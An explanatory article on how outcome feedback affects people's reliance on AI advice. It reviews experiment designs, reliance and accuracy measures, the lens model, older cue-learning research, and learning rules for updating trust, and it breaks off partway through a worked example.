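# Outcome feedback on AI correctness during assisted decision making

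## What outcome feedback is and how its effects are measured

Outcome feedback is the true answer to a case, which a person learns after deciding it. If an AI system advised on the decision, the person can then tell whether the advice and their own decision were right. For example, a doctor gets outcome feedback after reading a scan with a diagnostic program and later seeing the biopsy result. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact and then looks it up also gets outcome feedback.

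Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study the effects of outcome feedback in experiments where people decide a series of cases with an AI's help and see the correct answer after each one. People accept some of the AI's wrong advice and reject some of its right advice, and showing them the outcomes seems like an obvious way to reduce these errors. People could learn from the outcomes how often the AI is right, and follow it more or less overall. They could also learn which cases it tends to get right, and follow it selectively. Researchers' ability to distinguish these two kinds of learning depends on how they design the experiment and what they measure.

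### One trial, step by step

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 online participants predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. A trial with feedback ran as follows:

1. The participant read about a couple (their ages and races, how each had rated the other on six attributes, how well their interests matched) and set a slider between 0% and 100% for the chance of a second date.
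2. The AI's prediction for the same couple appeared, on the same scale.
3. The participant set the slider again. This second prediction counted towards payment.
4. The screen showed whether the couple had in fact gone on a second date.

Participants in the comparison conditions completed the first three steps but not the fourth. Ahn and colleagues had participants make all their first predictions in one block, before seeing any advice, and then go through the same couples again with the AI.

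A newer design replaces the AI's single prediction with a conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and updated their answers. After each update, they learned whether they were right and what the correct answer was.

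In some experiments, users don't give a first answer; they see the case and the advice together and decide once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, compare this "concurrent" design with the "sequential" one, in which users answer before seeing the advice. A first answer lets researchers see what the advice changed, but people may anchor on it, and many real decisions include no such step. The sequential design is still much more common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

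Few users outside the laboratory get step 4 so clearly. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The outcome of financial or dietary advice takes time to appear, the outcome of a job application depends on much besides the advice, and some historical or political questions never get a settled answer. Experiments with quick, unambiguous feedback therefore give users close to the best conditions for learning.

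### What the user sees, and what the user can infer

Once the correct answer is revealed, a trial falls into one of four combinations: the user and AI were both right, both were wrong, only the AI was right, or only the user was right. The user's first answer is the one to compare, since the final answer already includes the AI's influence. In a two-option task, the user and AI agree in the first two combinations, so the outcome can show that one did better only when they disagree.

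Users may disagree with an AI too rarely to learn much about which advice to reject. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 56% of cases, only the AI in 24%, only the user in 14%, and neither in 6%. Over twenty trials, the user can expect fewer than eight disagreements, and about three in which keeping their own answer would have been correct.

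Experimenters also differ in how they display the outcome. The simplest display shows only the true answer, as in the speed-dating task, where participants had to work out for themselves who had been closer. A verdict on the AI marks its advice as right or wrong, and a verdict on the user does the same for the user's decision. A running score adds up such verdicts over the cases so far. Many displays combine these types. Participants in the chatbot experiment saw a verdict on themselves and the true answer, from which they could infer the verdict on the chatbot. In a two-option task, a user who remembers both their own answer and the AI's can derive the true answer and both verdicts from any one of the three. With more options, a verdict that the AI was wrong does not reveal the true answer. A running score on its own shows how frequent errors are without users having to count them, but it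 does not show which cases they occurred in.

A stated accuracy figure is the closest of three kinds of help that are easy to confuse with outcome feedback. In one study of visual puzzles, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Users have such a figure before the first case, but it covers only how often the AI is right. Outcome feedback shows them which cases the AI got wrong, but they have to estimate its accuracy themselves.

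An explanation comes with the AI's advice, before the person makes the final decision, and gives the reasons for that advice. In the speed-dating study, some participants saw bar charts of the facts that most influenced the AI's prediction. An explanation can help with the current decision, but Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that it does so only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer. For example, an AI that reports that a maze has a way out can draw the path. Outcome feedback comes after the decision, so it can only help with later ones.

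A tutorial may include outcome feedback, but the feedback stops before the decisions that are measured. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and gave them feedback on two training reviews, then none on the sixteen that followed. Their results describe behaviour after a very short lesson, not under continuing feedback.

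### Measures of reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of following advice, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. A person may rely on an adviser they distrust if they judge that following the advice is the best option available.

The simplest measure is the level of reliance, the share of all cases in which the user's final decision matches the AI's. Calculating this agreement rate separately for correct and incorrect advice is more informative. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) sets out the common definitions, in which over-reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is wrong and under-reliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. The user's discrimination is the agreement rate when the AI is right minus the rate when it is wrong.

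Users can agree with the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong even if feedback has taught them nothing about it. For example, a user who never looks at the AI's advice might be right 70% of the time on a two-option task, whether or not the AI is right. This user will agree with the AI in 70% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, a discrimination of 40 points. A wider gap than in a comparable group without feedback is better evidence that users learned about the AI, although it could also come from users getting better at the task itself.

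First answers offer a way round the trap, and Schemmer and colleagues built their measures on them. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell there whether the user relied on the AI or simply thought the same. Four outcomes remain:

| First answer | AI's advice | User switches to the AI's answer | User keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
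| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | Correct self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first row that are correct AI reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the second row that are correct self-reliance.

Neither ratio means much without the other. In the hotel-review experiment, participants without explanations scored 29.6% on the first ratio and 71.9% on the second, so they gave up a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time and a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the high second ratio as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice and stand by their own judgment, but these participants seldom switched at all, and hardly more often when switching would have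 helped. Among participants who also saw explanations, the two switching rates were 38.9% and about 30.5%, a gap of roughly eight points instead of one and a half.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted 13 that report over-reliance, 8 that report under-reliance, 10 that use relative AI reliance and 9 that use relative self-reliance. The choice affects comparisons between studies because the measures can treat the same case differently. If the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, the older scheme of over- and under-reliance counts the case as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. The relative measures, which come from Schemmer and colleagues, exclude such cases.

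When answers are numbers, researchers mostly use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a participant first gives a couple a 40% chance of a second date and the AI gives them 80%. A final answer of 40% has a weight of 0, 60% a weight of 0.5, and 80% a weight of 1. The weight is above 1 if the participant goes past the AI's estimate (1.25 for a final answer of 90%) and negative if they move away from it (−0.25 for 30%). The measure is unreliable when the two starting numbers are close, because the difference between them is the denominator. The slider in the speed-dating task moved in steps of five points, so with a gap of ten points a single step would shift the weight by 0.5. Ahn and colleagues dropped all cases with a gap under 15 points. They had planned a threshold of five, and checked that the choice did not alter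 their conclusions.

Weight of advice does not depend on whether the AI was right. Ahn and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it separates the user's behaviour from the AI's performance and because users often cannot know which of a 90%-accurate AI's predictions will be wrong. They recommend that future studies report it alongside measures that do account for the AI's correctness. The limitation is serious for studying what feedback teaches, because a rise in average weight from 0.5 to 0.7 shows that people moved further towards the AI's advice, but not whether they did so when the AI was right.

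### From reliance to accuracy

In a two-option task a final decision is correct in exactly two situations. Either the user follows right advice, or the user overrides wrong advice. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, and A_right and A_wrong are the two agreement rates, then

accuracy = a · A_right + (1 − a)(1 − A_wrong)

The table works this out for an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| Agreement when the AI is right | Agreement when the AI is wrong | Level of reliance | Discrimination | Final accuracy |
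|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 76% | 20 points | 72% |
| 90% | 70% | 86% | 20 points | 78% |
| 85% | 35% | 75% | 50 points | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% |

Compared with the first row, a user who starts following the AI ten points more often on every kind of case gains six points of accuracy (second row). This user has learned nothing about which advice is wrong and gains only because the AI is right more often than not. A user who learns to spot bad advice gains nine points (third row), while the level of reliance barely changes. An experimenter who recorded only the level of reliance would conclude that this user had not changed, and one who recorded only accuracy could not tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

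Always following the AI gives 80% accuracy, and no user without discrimination can do better. To beat the AI, a user must override more pieces of wrong advice than right advice. This AI gives right advice four times as often as wrong advice, so the user's rate of overriding must be more than four times as high on wrong advice. The user in the third row just meets this condition, overriding 65% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice. Researchers use the term human-AI synergy for the amount by which the pair outperforms the better of the two working alone. Here the synergy is one percentage point if the user alone would score below 80%. A higher level of agreement can help a user beat the AI only if the user already discriminates. For example, agreeing with 95% of right advice and 75% of wrong advice would also give 81% accuracy.

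How often a user follows an AI's advice does not by itself determine the accuracy of the final decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case. If the AI is right two thirds of the time and the user follows it two thirds of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice the user rejects.

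With more than two options, a user who rejects wrong advice must still find the right answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore measure "recovery", the share of wrong-advice cases that the user gets right. In their study with multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, the AI was right on 60% of the items. Participants who saw explanations written by a language model agreed with 89.2% of the right advice and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong advice, for an accuracy of 72.5%. Those who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of the right advice and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy was 48.5%, compared with the 60% they would have scored by always copying the AI.

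### Grading by outcome or by strategy

The definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance so far depend on how each case turned out. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a mistake. Nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known, and under it, a patient who saw the best doctor in the world and had bad luck relied inappropriately. Identical choices can also get opposite grades. If an AI makes the same recommendation for two loan applicants with identical files, and one repays while the other defaults, following the AI was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should obviously follow the AI when unsure, but doing so counts as over-reliance in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

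They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If that expectation rests only on past performance, the best strategy is always to follow whichever of the two has the better record, and this can never outperform the better one alone. To do better, a person has to use information about the case, as photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow, or about the advice, such as knowing that this AI almost never raises a false alarm.

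The objection is strongest when the AI's errors are random. Schemmer and colleagues concede that a person should then defer to whoever is better on average, and they intend their measures for tasks where many of the errors follow a pattern that people could learn to recognize. Outcome grades are also more reliable when averaged than when used to judge single choices. If two groups see the same cases and the same advice, bad luck affects both alike, so a difference in how often they agree with wrong advice is still informative. Users lack this protection because they receive outcome feedback one case at a time. A person who sensibly follows a good AI's advice on a case where it makes a rare error sees only that the answer was wrong.

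In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a measure based on the strategic view. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person picks the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They compare this with the level for an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and knows how likely each is to be right. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than this benchmark, and under-reliance means following it less often. They divide any shortfall in performance into a reliance loss, from following the AI too much or too little overall, and a discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases. Researchers must estimate the benchmark from data. When every case is a unique text, the estimate can overfit, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound.

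They applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which also used law school admission questions. Its designers had suspected that over-reliance was why explanations did not help. Participants did follow the AI more often than the benchmark, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, so correcting only the level of reliance would have improved performance by almost nothing.

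## What earlier research found about learning from outcomes

Psychologists studied how people learn from outcomes long before they could test this with AI advisers. Most of this research uses multiple-cue probability learning experiments, in which people learn to predict an outcome from several cues, each only partly reliable. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on these experiments and the simpler single-cue version. An AI's advice is also a partly reliable cue, so this work gives some idea of what people could learn about an AI by seeing outcomes.

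### Learning how much each cue is worth

In 1965, Todd and Hammond ran an experiment in which students estimated a number on the back of each card. They used three cues shown on the card: the size of a circle, the position of a line across it, and the position of a pointer on its edge.

The approach goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who held that people must judge an uncertain world from cues that are sometimes wrong. In 1951 Brunswik and Herma made objects heavier on one side than on the other in two thirds or four fifths of cases, and this was enough to create an illusion about the objects' weight. Smedslund ran the first experiment with several cues in 1955 and found that people learned slowly and inefficiently, and that individuals differed widely. From the 1960s Kenneth Hammond and his students in the United States, and Björkman and Brehmer in Sweden, turned the method into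 a research programme.

Some later results were more encouraging. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The ideal weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and participants used weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. In a companion experiment, 29 nurses saw the correct answer after every prediction, and within 20 trials they had the three cues in the right order of importance. Halfway through, the experimenters swapped the weights of the best cue and the useless one. The nurses adjusted, but did not get the new order right until the third block of 20 trials.

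People can therefore learn roughly how useful a cue is from outcomes within tens of trials. Rose (1974), in *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance*, lists several limits on this, drawing on a review by Slovic and Lichtenstein. People learn curved relationships between a cue and the outcome more slowly than straight ones. They find it easier to learn which cue to use than how a cue they know is useful relates to the outcome. When a task has one strong cue, adding a weaker second cue makes their predictions worse.

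### The lens model equation

Hammond and his colleagues wanted to know why a person's predictions fall short. A person may weigh the cues wrongly, or may weigh them correctly on average but unsteadily, or the cues may simply not contain enough information. The lens model, which they developed from Brunswik's ideas, separates these causes. It uses two linear regressions on the same cues, one predicting the true outcomes and the other predicting the person's judgments. Rose gives the equation in the form that Tucker published in 1964:

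r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement | Correlation between the person's judgments and the true outcomes |
| R_e | Predictability of the task | Correlation between the true outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues |
| R_s | Consistency of the person | Correlation between the judgments and the best linear prediction of them from the cues |
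| G | Knowledge, or matching | Correlation between the two linear predictions |
| C | Nonlinear matching | Correlation between what the two linear predictions leave unexplained |

The derivation starts by scaling the outcomes and the judgments to variance 1, so that their correlation equals their covariance. Each is then split into its linear prediction from the cues and a remainder. The predictions have variances R_e² and R_s², and the remainders have variances 1−R_e² and 1−R_s². The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both predictions. The covariance of outcomes and judgments is therefore the covariance of the two predictions, G·R_e·R_s, plus the covariance of the two remainders, which is the second term.

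In the experiment with 57 people, the best possible predictions correlated 0.83 with the outcomes, so R_e is 0.83. Participants' judgments correlated about 0.85 with the ideal predictions, and this correlation equals G·R_s. Their consistency, R_s, was about 0.90, so G is about 0.94. The first term of the equation is then 0.85 × 0.83, or about 0.71. Actual achievement was about 0.73, which leaves 0.02 for the second term and implies a C of about 0.1. These are rounded averages, so the true C could well be zero.

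The equation also shows that perfect consistency would have helped these participants more than perfect knowledge. They would have reached about 0.78 with perfect consistency and the same knowledge, but only 0.75 with perfect knowledge and the same consistency. They had mostly learned how much each cue mattered, but applied this knowledge unevenly from case to case.

### How correct feedback can make people worse

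Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) reported that people who received outcome feedback in a multiple-cue task did worse than people who received none. Sieck and Arkes (2005) cite this result in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* as a main reason for doubting that experience improves judgment. The result seems odd because the feedback was true and participants could have ignored it.

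A simple case shows how it can happen. Suppose a rule for a two-option task is right 70% of the time, and nothing in the cases indicates when it will be wrong. Someone who always follows the rule scores 70%. Now suppose someone follows the rule after each success and does the opposite after each error. This person follows the rule on 70% of cases and reverses it on 30%, and scores

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

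Out of 100 cases, the person gets 49 right by following the rule and 9 by reversing it. A person without feedback sees no errors to react to, and may keep following the rule.

It also takes many outcomes to learn which of two imperfect rules is better. If one rule is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and a person tries each on ten separate cases, the worse rule will do at least as well as the better one about 40% of the time. Someone who switches after a bad run will often switch to the worse rule.

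People follow the 70% pattern even in tasks with no cues. In the standard experiment, they guess over many trials which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random in 60% of trials, the best strategy is to guess red every time. Many people instead guess red about as often as it comes on. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it lowers the expected score from 60% to 52%. Payment improves performance. In an experiment by Siegel, cited in *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991), people given the higher of two payments chose the more frequent light 95% of the time.

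One reason for matching is that people expect a pattern. To test this, Peterson and Ulehla (1965) had 21 participants throw a die to produce the random events and showed another 21 sequences prepared in advance. Those who threw the die chose the more frequent event more often, presumably because they could see that there was no pattern.

Brehmer made a similar argument about learning from experience in general in 1980. According to Callahan's *The Effects of Feedback, Forecast, and Standard Error Information on Policy Decisions* (1990), Brehmer attributed the problem to people's expectations rather than to the feedback. People assume that the world is perfectly predictable, so they look for a rule that fits every case. No such rule exists in an uncertain task, so every rule they try eventually fails. They can discard each one and still believe that a perfect rule exists. Researchers who tried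 to change this expectation had very little success.

Callahan tried a different remedy for the harm from outcome feedback. Some participants received a forecast from a linear model before each decision, some received the forecast's standard error (a measure of how far off such forecasts usually are), and some received outcome feedback afterwards. Each aid improved decisions on most measures. Callahan expected the two aids together to overcome the harm, but they did not.

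### News about the task and news about oneself

Another difficulty, according to Hogarth and colleagues, is that a single outcome gives people information both about how the task works and about how well they are doing. A student who gets a low grade for an essay cannot tell from the grade alone whether the essay was poor or the teacher marks strictly.

They built a task to study this. On each trial participants saw a number, W, and chose another number, Q. The correct value D was 20·W − 1,020 plus a random error. Participants never saw D. They saw only a score:

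points = 500 − a·(Q − D)²

The constant *a* determines how much an error lowers the score, which Hogarth and colleagues call exactingness. If a participant misses D by 50, the score is 475 when *a* is 0.01 and −750 when *a* is 0.5. Performance is the same in both cases, but a participant who does not know the formula could easily take the second score as proof of a bad strategy.

Hogarth and colleagues predicted that severity would have two opposite effects. Some severity is necessary for learning, because with no severity (*a* = 0) everyone scores 500 whatever they do. But in a severe environment even a good strategy earns many low scores, which lead people to abandon it and look for another. Across five experiments, performance was best at intermediate severity. Payment for good performance helped when scoring was lenient but not when it was severe. When the researchers removed the harmful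 effect of severity, performance rose with severity, consistent with their account.

In most AI experiments, users see the true answer and not just a score, but this feedback still mixes information about the AI with information about the user's own judgment. A user who follows wrong advice from an AI could conclude that the AI is poor, that the case was unusually hard, or that they are bad at judging when to follow the AI. Each conclusion calls for different behaviour on the next case.

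### When experience does teach

Outcome feedback sometimes works. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that to learn from experience, people need immediate and accurate feedback and a predictable task. Sieck and Arkes describe a study of bridge players by Keren that fits this. Expert players estimated their chances of making a contract extremely well, while less experienced players were overconfident. Keren attributed the difference to practice in a highly structured game where players regularly learn the result.

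Sieck and Arkes also describe an experiment by Dougherty, in which participants studied the symptoms and diseases of either 80 or 240 fictitious patients and then diagnosed 48 new ones. Those who had studied more patients made more correct diagnoses but were hardly more confident, so their confidence was closer to their accuracy. While studying, participants saw the outcomes without making diagnoses or having a strategy of their own that an outcome could seem to refute. This may be part of why more experience helped.

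### Telling people about the cues instead

If outcomes are hard to learn from, an experimenter can tell people directly how the cues relate to the outcome, or to their own judgments. This is called cognitive feedback. Todd and Hammond compared it with outcome feedback in their experiment with the circles. One group of students saw the correct number after each estimate. Another was told how strongly each cue was related to the correct number and how strongly their own estimates depended on each cue. A third group received both kinds.

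The students who received cognitive feedback did better than those who received only outcomes, and adding outcomes to cognitive feedback brought no further gain. In the same year, Newton had people predict students' grades from four cues and varied which parts of the cognitive feedback they received. Accuracy improved in the three conditions where participants were told how strongly each cue was related to the grades. Participants thus benefited from information about the task, but there is less evidence that information about their own habits would be enough.

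Rose raises two objections to these comparisons. In the studies that showed an advantage for cognitive feedback, participants received information with no random error, while real feedback usually contains some. Cognitive feedback also requires someone to analyse the task first, and most people who make complex decisions have no such analysis.

The advantage does not always appear, either. In *The Effect of Different Forms of Accounting Feedback*, Smith (1997) had 60 people set a product's price over 15 rounds. One group received no accounting feedback, one received outcomes, and one received outcomes plus information about the task. Smith found no difference in performance between the groups. With about 20 people per group and only 15 decisions each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

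The equivalent of cognitive feedback for someone working with an AI would be a statement such as "this system is right 95% of the time on clear images and 60% on blurred ones". Without it, the user would have to work out these rates from a long series of outcomes.

### A useful rule that people abandon

*Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) is the most direct forerunner of experiments with AI advice. Participants saw each student's grades in three courses and decided whether the student had earned honours. The researchers gave them a rule that was right 70% of the time: answer "honours" if the student has two or more A's, and "no honours" otherwise.

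Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, describe an earlier study that varied the instructions, payment and feedback. One version of the instructions warned participants that most people cannot beat 70% and that those who try do much worse. Most participants still departed from the decision rule they were given, and scored lower than they would have by always following it. They departed from it more when they received feedback.

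Payment also lowered accuracy. Unpaid participants got 66% right, and those paid for their performance got 63%. If participants were as likely to depart from the rule when it was right as when it was wrong, these scores correspond to following it in 90% and about 83% of cases. Participants who cared more about the result apparently tried harder to find something better than the rule, but the three grades contained little information that could help them.

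Arkes and colleagues suggested that feedback makes people more likely to change their hypothesis after an error. The rule is only right some of the time, so people cannot tell whether an error means that the rule is bad, and they may be abandoning the best strategy available. Liang and colleagues note that participants may also have doubted the rule, trusted their own knowledge of college grades, had too little practice, or taken the warning as a challenge. Any of these could explain why people departed from the rule at all, but changing hypotheses after errors more easily explains why feedback increased the departures.

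A second experiment by Arkes and colleagues examined confidence. Participants picked which of three baseball players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident than people who knew less, but they used this rule less and got fewer answers right. The researchers did not assign participants' level of knowledge, so the experiment cannot show that confidence was the cause.

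In *Effect of Input From a Mechanical Model on Clinical Judgment*, Peterson and Pitz (1986) found a similar effect of feedback with numerical estimates. They had 20 business students predict how many games a baseball team had won from three of the team's statistics. Before each prediction, students saw the estimate of a statistical model built from their own earlier judgments. Seeing this estimate improved their predictions, but they remained less accurate than the model. Their predictions differed most from the model's estimates when the three statistics conflicted, and outcome feedback made them differ even more.

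### Feedback that changes beliefs but not behaviour

Sieck and Arkes returned to the question with a more realistic task and a longer learning period. In their first experiment, 114 students played lawyers who had to guess whether prospective jurors favoured letting terminally ill patients end their own lives. The jurors were real people who had answered a national survey. The students saw each juror's age, political party, alcohol use, attendance at religious services and view of premarital sex.

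About half of the participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. The researchers told them it had been right 77% of the time on the people used to build it and might do slightly worse on new ones. On new people, it was right 74% of the time. Participants judged 120 jurors, with or without outcome feedback, and then another 60 without feedback. Those who had the equation could use it throughout.

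Feedback made no reliable difference to accuracy in the final 60 cases. Participants with the equation got 65% right whether or not they had received feedback, and those without it got 61% or 62%. Relying on the best single cue alone would have given 70%. All groups were about 75% confident on average. Among participants with the equation, those who had received feedback looked at it in 30% of cases and those who hadn't looked at it in 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

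At the end, participants who had access to the equation estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. Those without feedback estimated 61% on average, and those with feedback 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups. Feedback therefore made people more realistic about their accuracy relative to the equation's. But those who received it still thought they did about as well as the equation when the two disagreed, which gave them little reason to consult it more often.

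This experiment does not contradict the earlier ones. If feedback harms people by making them react to each error, the harm should fade once the feedback stops, and Sieck and Arkes measured behaviour only after it had stopped. Participants also saw the equation's prediction only when they asked for it, so for many outcomes they could not tell whether it had been right. In a later experiment, Sieck and Arkes gave participants more elaborate feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy, and this did increase their use of the equation. *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* reports that showing people how their results with a rule compare with their results without it also increases their use of the rule.

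### Treating AI advice as one more cue

If an AI's advice is a strong cue that users can combine with everything else in a case, the older findings support specific predictions. Users would learn roughly how reliable the advice is within tens of cases, but they would apply that knowledge inconsistently and lose accuracy as a result. If an update made the AI better or worse, they would take longer to notice the change than they took to learn how reliable the AI was originally. If the AI is better than they are but makes errors they cannot foresee, feedback could make them follow it less, because each error gives them a reason to try something else.

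The lens model also helps us ask more precisely whether feedback teaches people when the AI is right or only how often. A linear model gives the AI's advice the same weight in every case. A user who learns the right weight raises G, and a user who applies it consistently raises R_s, but neither has learned to recognise wrong advice. That would require weighting the advice more heavily in some cases than in others, which a linear model cannot represent. Any success at this would appear in C, unless the researcher adds to the model the feature that marks the AI's bad cases. In the example with 57 people, C was close to zero, but the task gave them nothing of this kind to learn. Experiments that do include nonlinear relationships find that people learn them slowly.

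The comparison with a cue has limits. The pointer on a card gives only a number, while an AI proposes an answer to the user's question. It usually bases that answer on much of the same evidence, so its advice overlaps with the other cues. Users can also compare the advice with their own first answer before they see the outcome, and they may have opinions about AI that they wouldn't have about a pointer's position.

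An AI is also usually harder to inspect than the honours rule. Participants could see exactly how that rule reached its answer and knew it would treat the next report card the same way. Someone who sees an AI fail on one image often cannot tell which other images it will fail on.

The largest difference is in the best strategy. In the honours task, participants could hardly do better than to follow the rule every time, so any attempt to be selective was likely to lower their accuracy. Many AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from their users, and people who use such a system selectively can be more accurate than either they or the system would be alone. Liang and colleagues designed their experiments around this possibility. Participants judged mammograms or the direction of moving dots with advice from an algorithm, which the researchers told them was right 70% of the time.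 Typical participants were right on about 95% of the easy items and 52% of the hard ones.

With equal numbers of easy and hard items, these figures imply a score of about 74% for someone who never uses the algorithm, 70% for someone who always follows it, and 83% for someone who uses it only on the hard items. Participants largely ignored the algorithm on easy items and relied on it for hard ones, so people can use an algorithm selectively when that improves their score. But the algorithm was equally accurate on both kinds of item, so participants only had to notice which items they found hard, and did not have to learn where the algorithm went wrong.

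## How each outcome changes the user's estimate of the AI

Researchers ask users after each outcome how likely the AI is to be right next time, then compare the changes in this estimate with those a learning rule would produce. Some of these comparisons suggest that users change their estimates too slowly. Other experiments measure users' choices and find that users become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do.

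### One update under three learning rules

Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time. How far one outcome should move this estimate depends on how much evidence the user already has. The beta-binomial model, the standard Bayesian model for outcomes that are either right or wrong, expresses this evidence as a number of imagined past cases. With a weight of ten, the user starts as if the AI had already got 8 of 10 cases right, and then adds the real cases to the imagined ones:

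estimate = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) / (imagined cases + observed cases)

If the AI now gets 5 of 10 cases right, the estimate falls to 13/20, or 65%. The order of the outcomes doesn't affect the estimate.

After one case, the user's estimate falls from 80% to 8/11 (72.7%) if the AI was wrong, or rises to 9/11 (81.8%) if it was right. The error changes the estimate four times as much as the success, even though the user has no bias against the AI, because the user already expected a right answer.

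The second rule corrects a fixed share of each prediction error, which is the gap between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the estimate. Psychologists call it the delta rule, and the share α is the learning rate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

With α at 0.1, an estimate of 80% falls to 72% after an error or rises to 82% after a success. The Bayesian update has the same form, but its learning rate falls as evidence accumulates, from 1/11 on the first case to 1/20 on the tenth. With a fixed rate, the user's estimate stays equally responsive to new outcomes however many cases they have seen, and recent outcomes always count for more than older ones.

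Under the third rule, users keep no running estimate. They recall past cases when they need one. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, describe a model of this kind for people who searched aerial images with help from either an automated assistant or a human commander. Each memory in the model consists of a situation, a choice and an outcome. Its strength depends on how often and how recently the person had that experience:

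activation = log(Σ t^−d) + noise

Here t is the time since each occurrence and d is the rate of decay. The model blends the outcomes of memories into one expectation, giving more weight to memories that are more active and more similar to the current situation. In the example, if we treat the starting 80% as ten older memories, set d to 0.5, and ignore noise and similarity, a memory's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its age.

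The table compares the rules, with an extra row for a user who changes their estimate only half as much as Bayes' rule would after each outcome. In the last two columns, the AI gets 5 of 10 cases right.

| Rule (starting from 80%) | After one error | After one success | Five errors, then five successes | Five successes, then five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, weight of ten | 72.7% | 81.8% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
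| Half of each Bayesian step | 76.4% | 80.9% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Fixed learning rate of 0.1 | 72.0% | 82.0% | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| Memory for past cases | 65.0% | 83.8% | 69.7% | 50.7% |

The fixed rate and the memory rule give similar estimates after ten cases, so they will often be hard to tell apart in experiments. They differ more in the kinds of learning they can describe. The first two rules track one number, so on their own they can only describe a user learning how often the AI is right. The memory rule can also describe a user learning when the AI is right, because a blurred image would mainly remind the user of earlier blurred images. Lebiere and colleagues use their model to estimate the assistant's reliability both overall and for a specified kind of case. The overall estimate was close to people's own ratings.

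### Which rule fits people's estimates

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of learning rules. It reanalyses three experiments in which 240 students sorted ships into six types with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students saw the right answer, their own answer and the adviser's. They then used a slider to estimate the chance that the adviser would be right about the next ship. Each student did this 120 or 160 times. In most conditions the adviser's accuracy changed without warning, for example from 95% to 55% and back.

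The rule that fitted best overall was a delta rule with two speeds. It assumes that people keep two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. They report the slow one unless the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that the adviser has changed, and then they report the fast one. This rule fitted best in seven of the eight conditions and came second in the other because of a single student with an unusual pattern of answers.

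The average learning rates were between 0.01 and 0.04 for the slow estimate and between 0.11 and 0.44 for the fast one. Take a user who starts at 80%, with rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 31 points, which are close to the averages in one condition:

1. The adviser makes an error. The slow estimate falls to 78% and the fast one to 52%. The gap is 26 points, so the user reports 78%.
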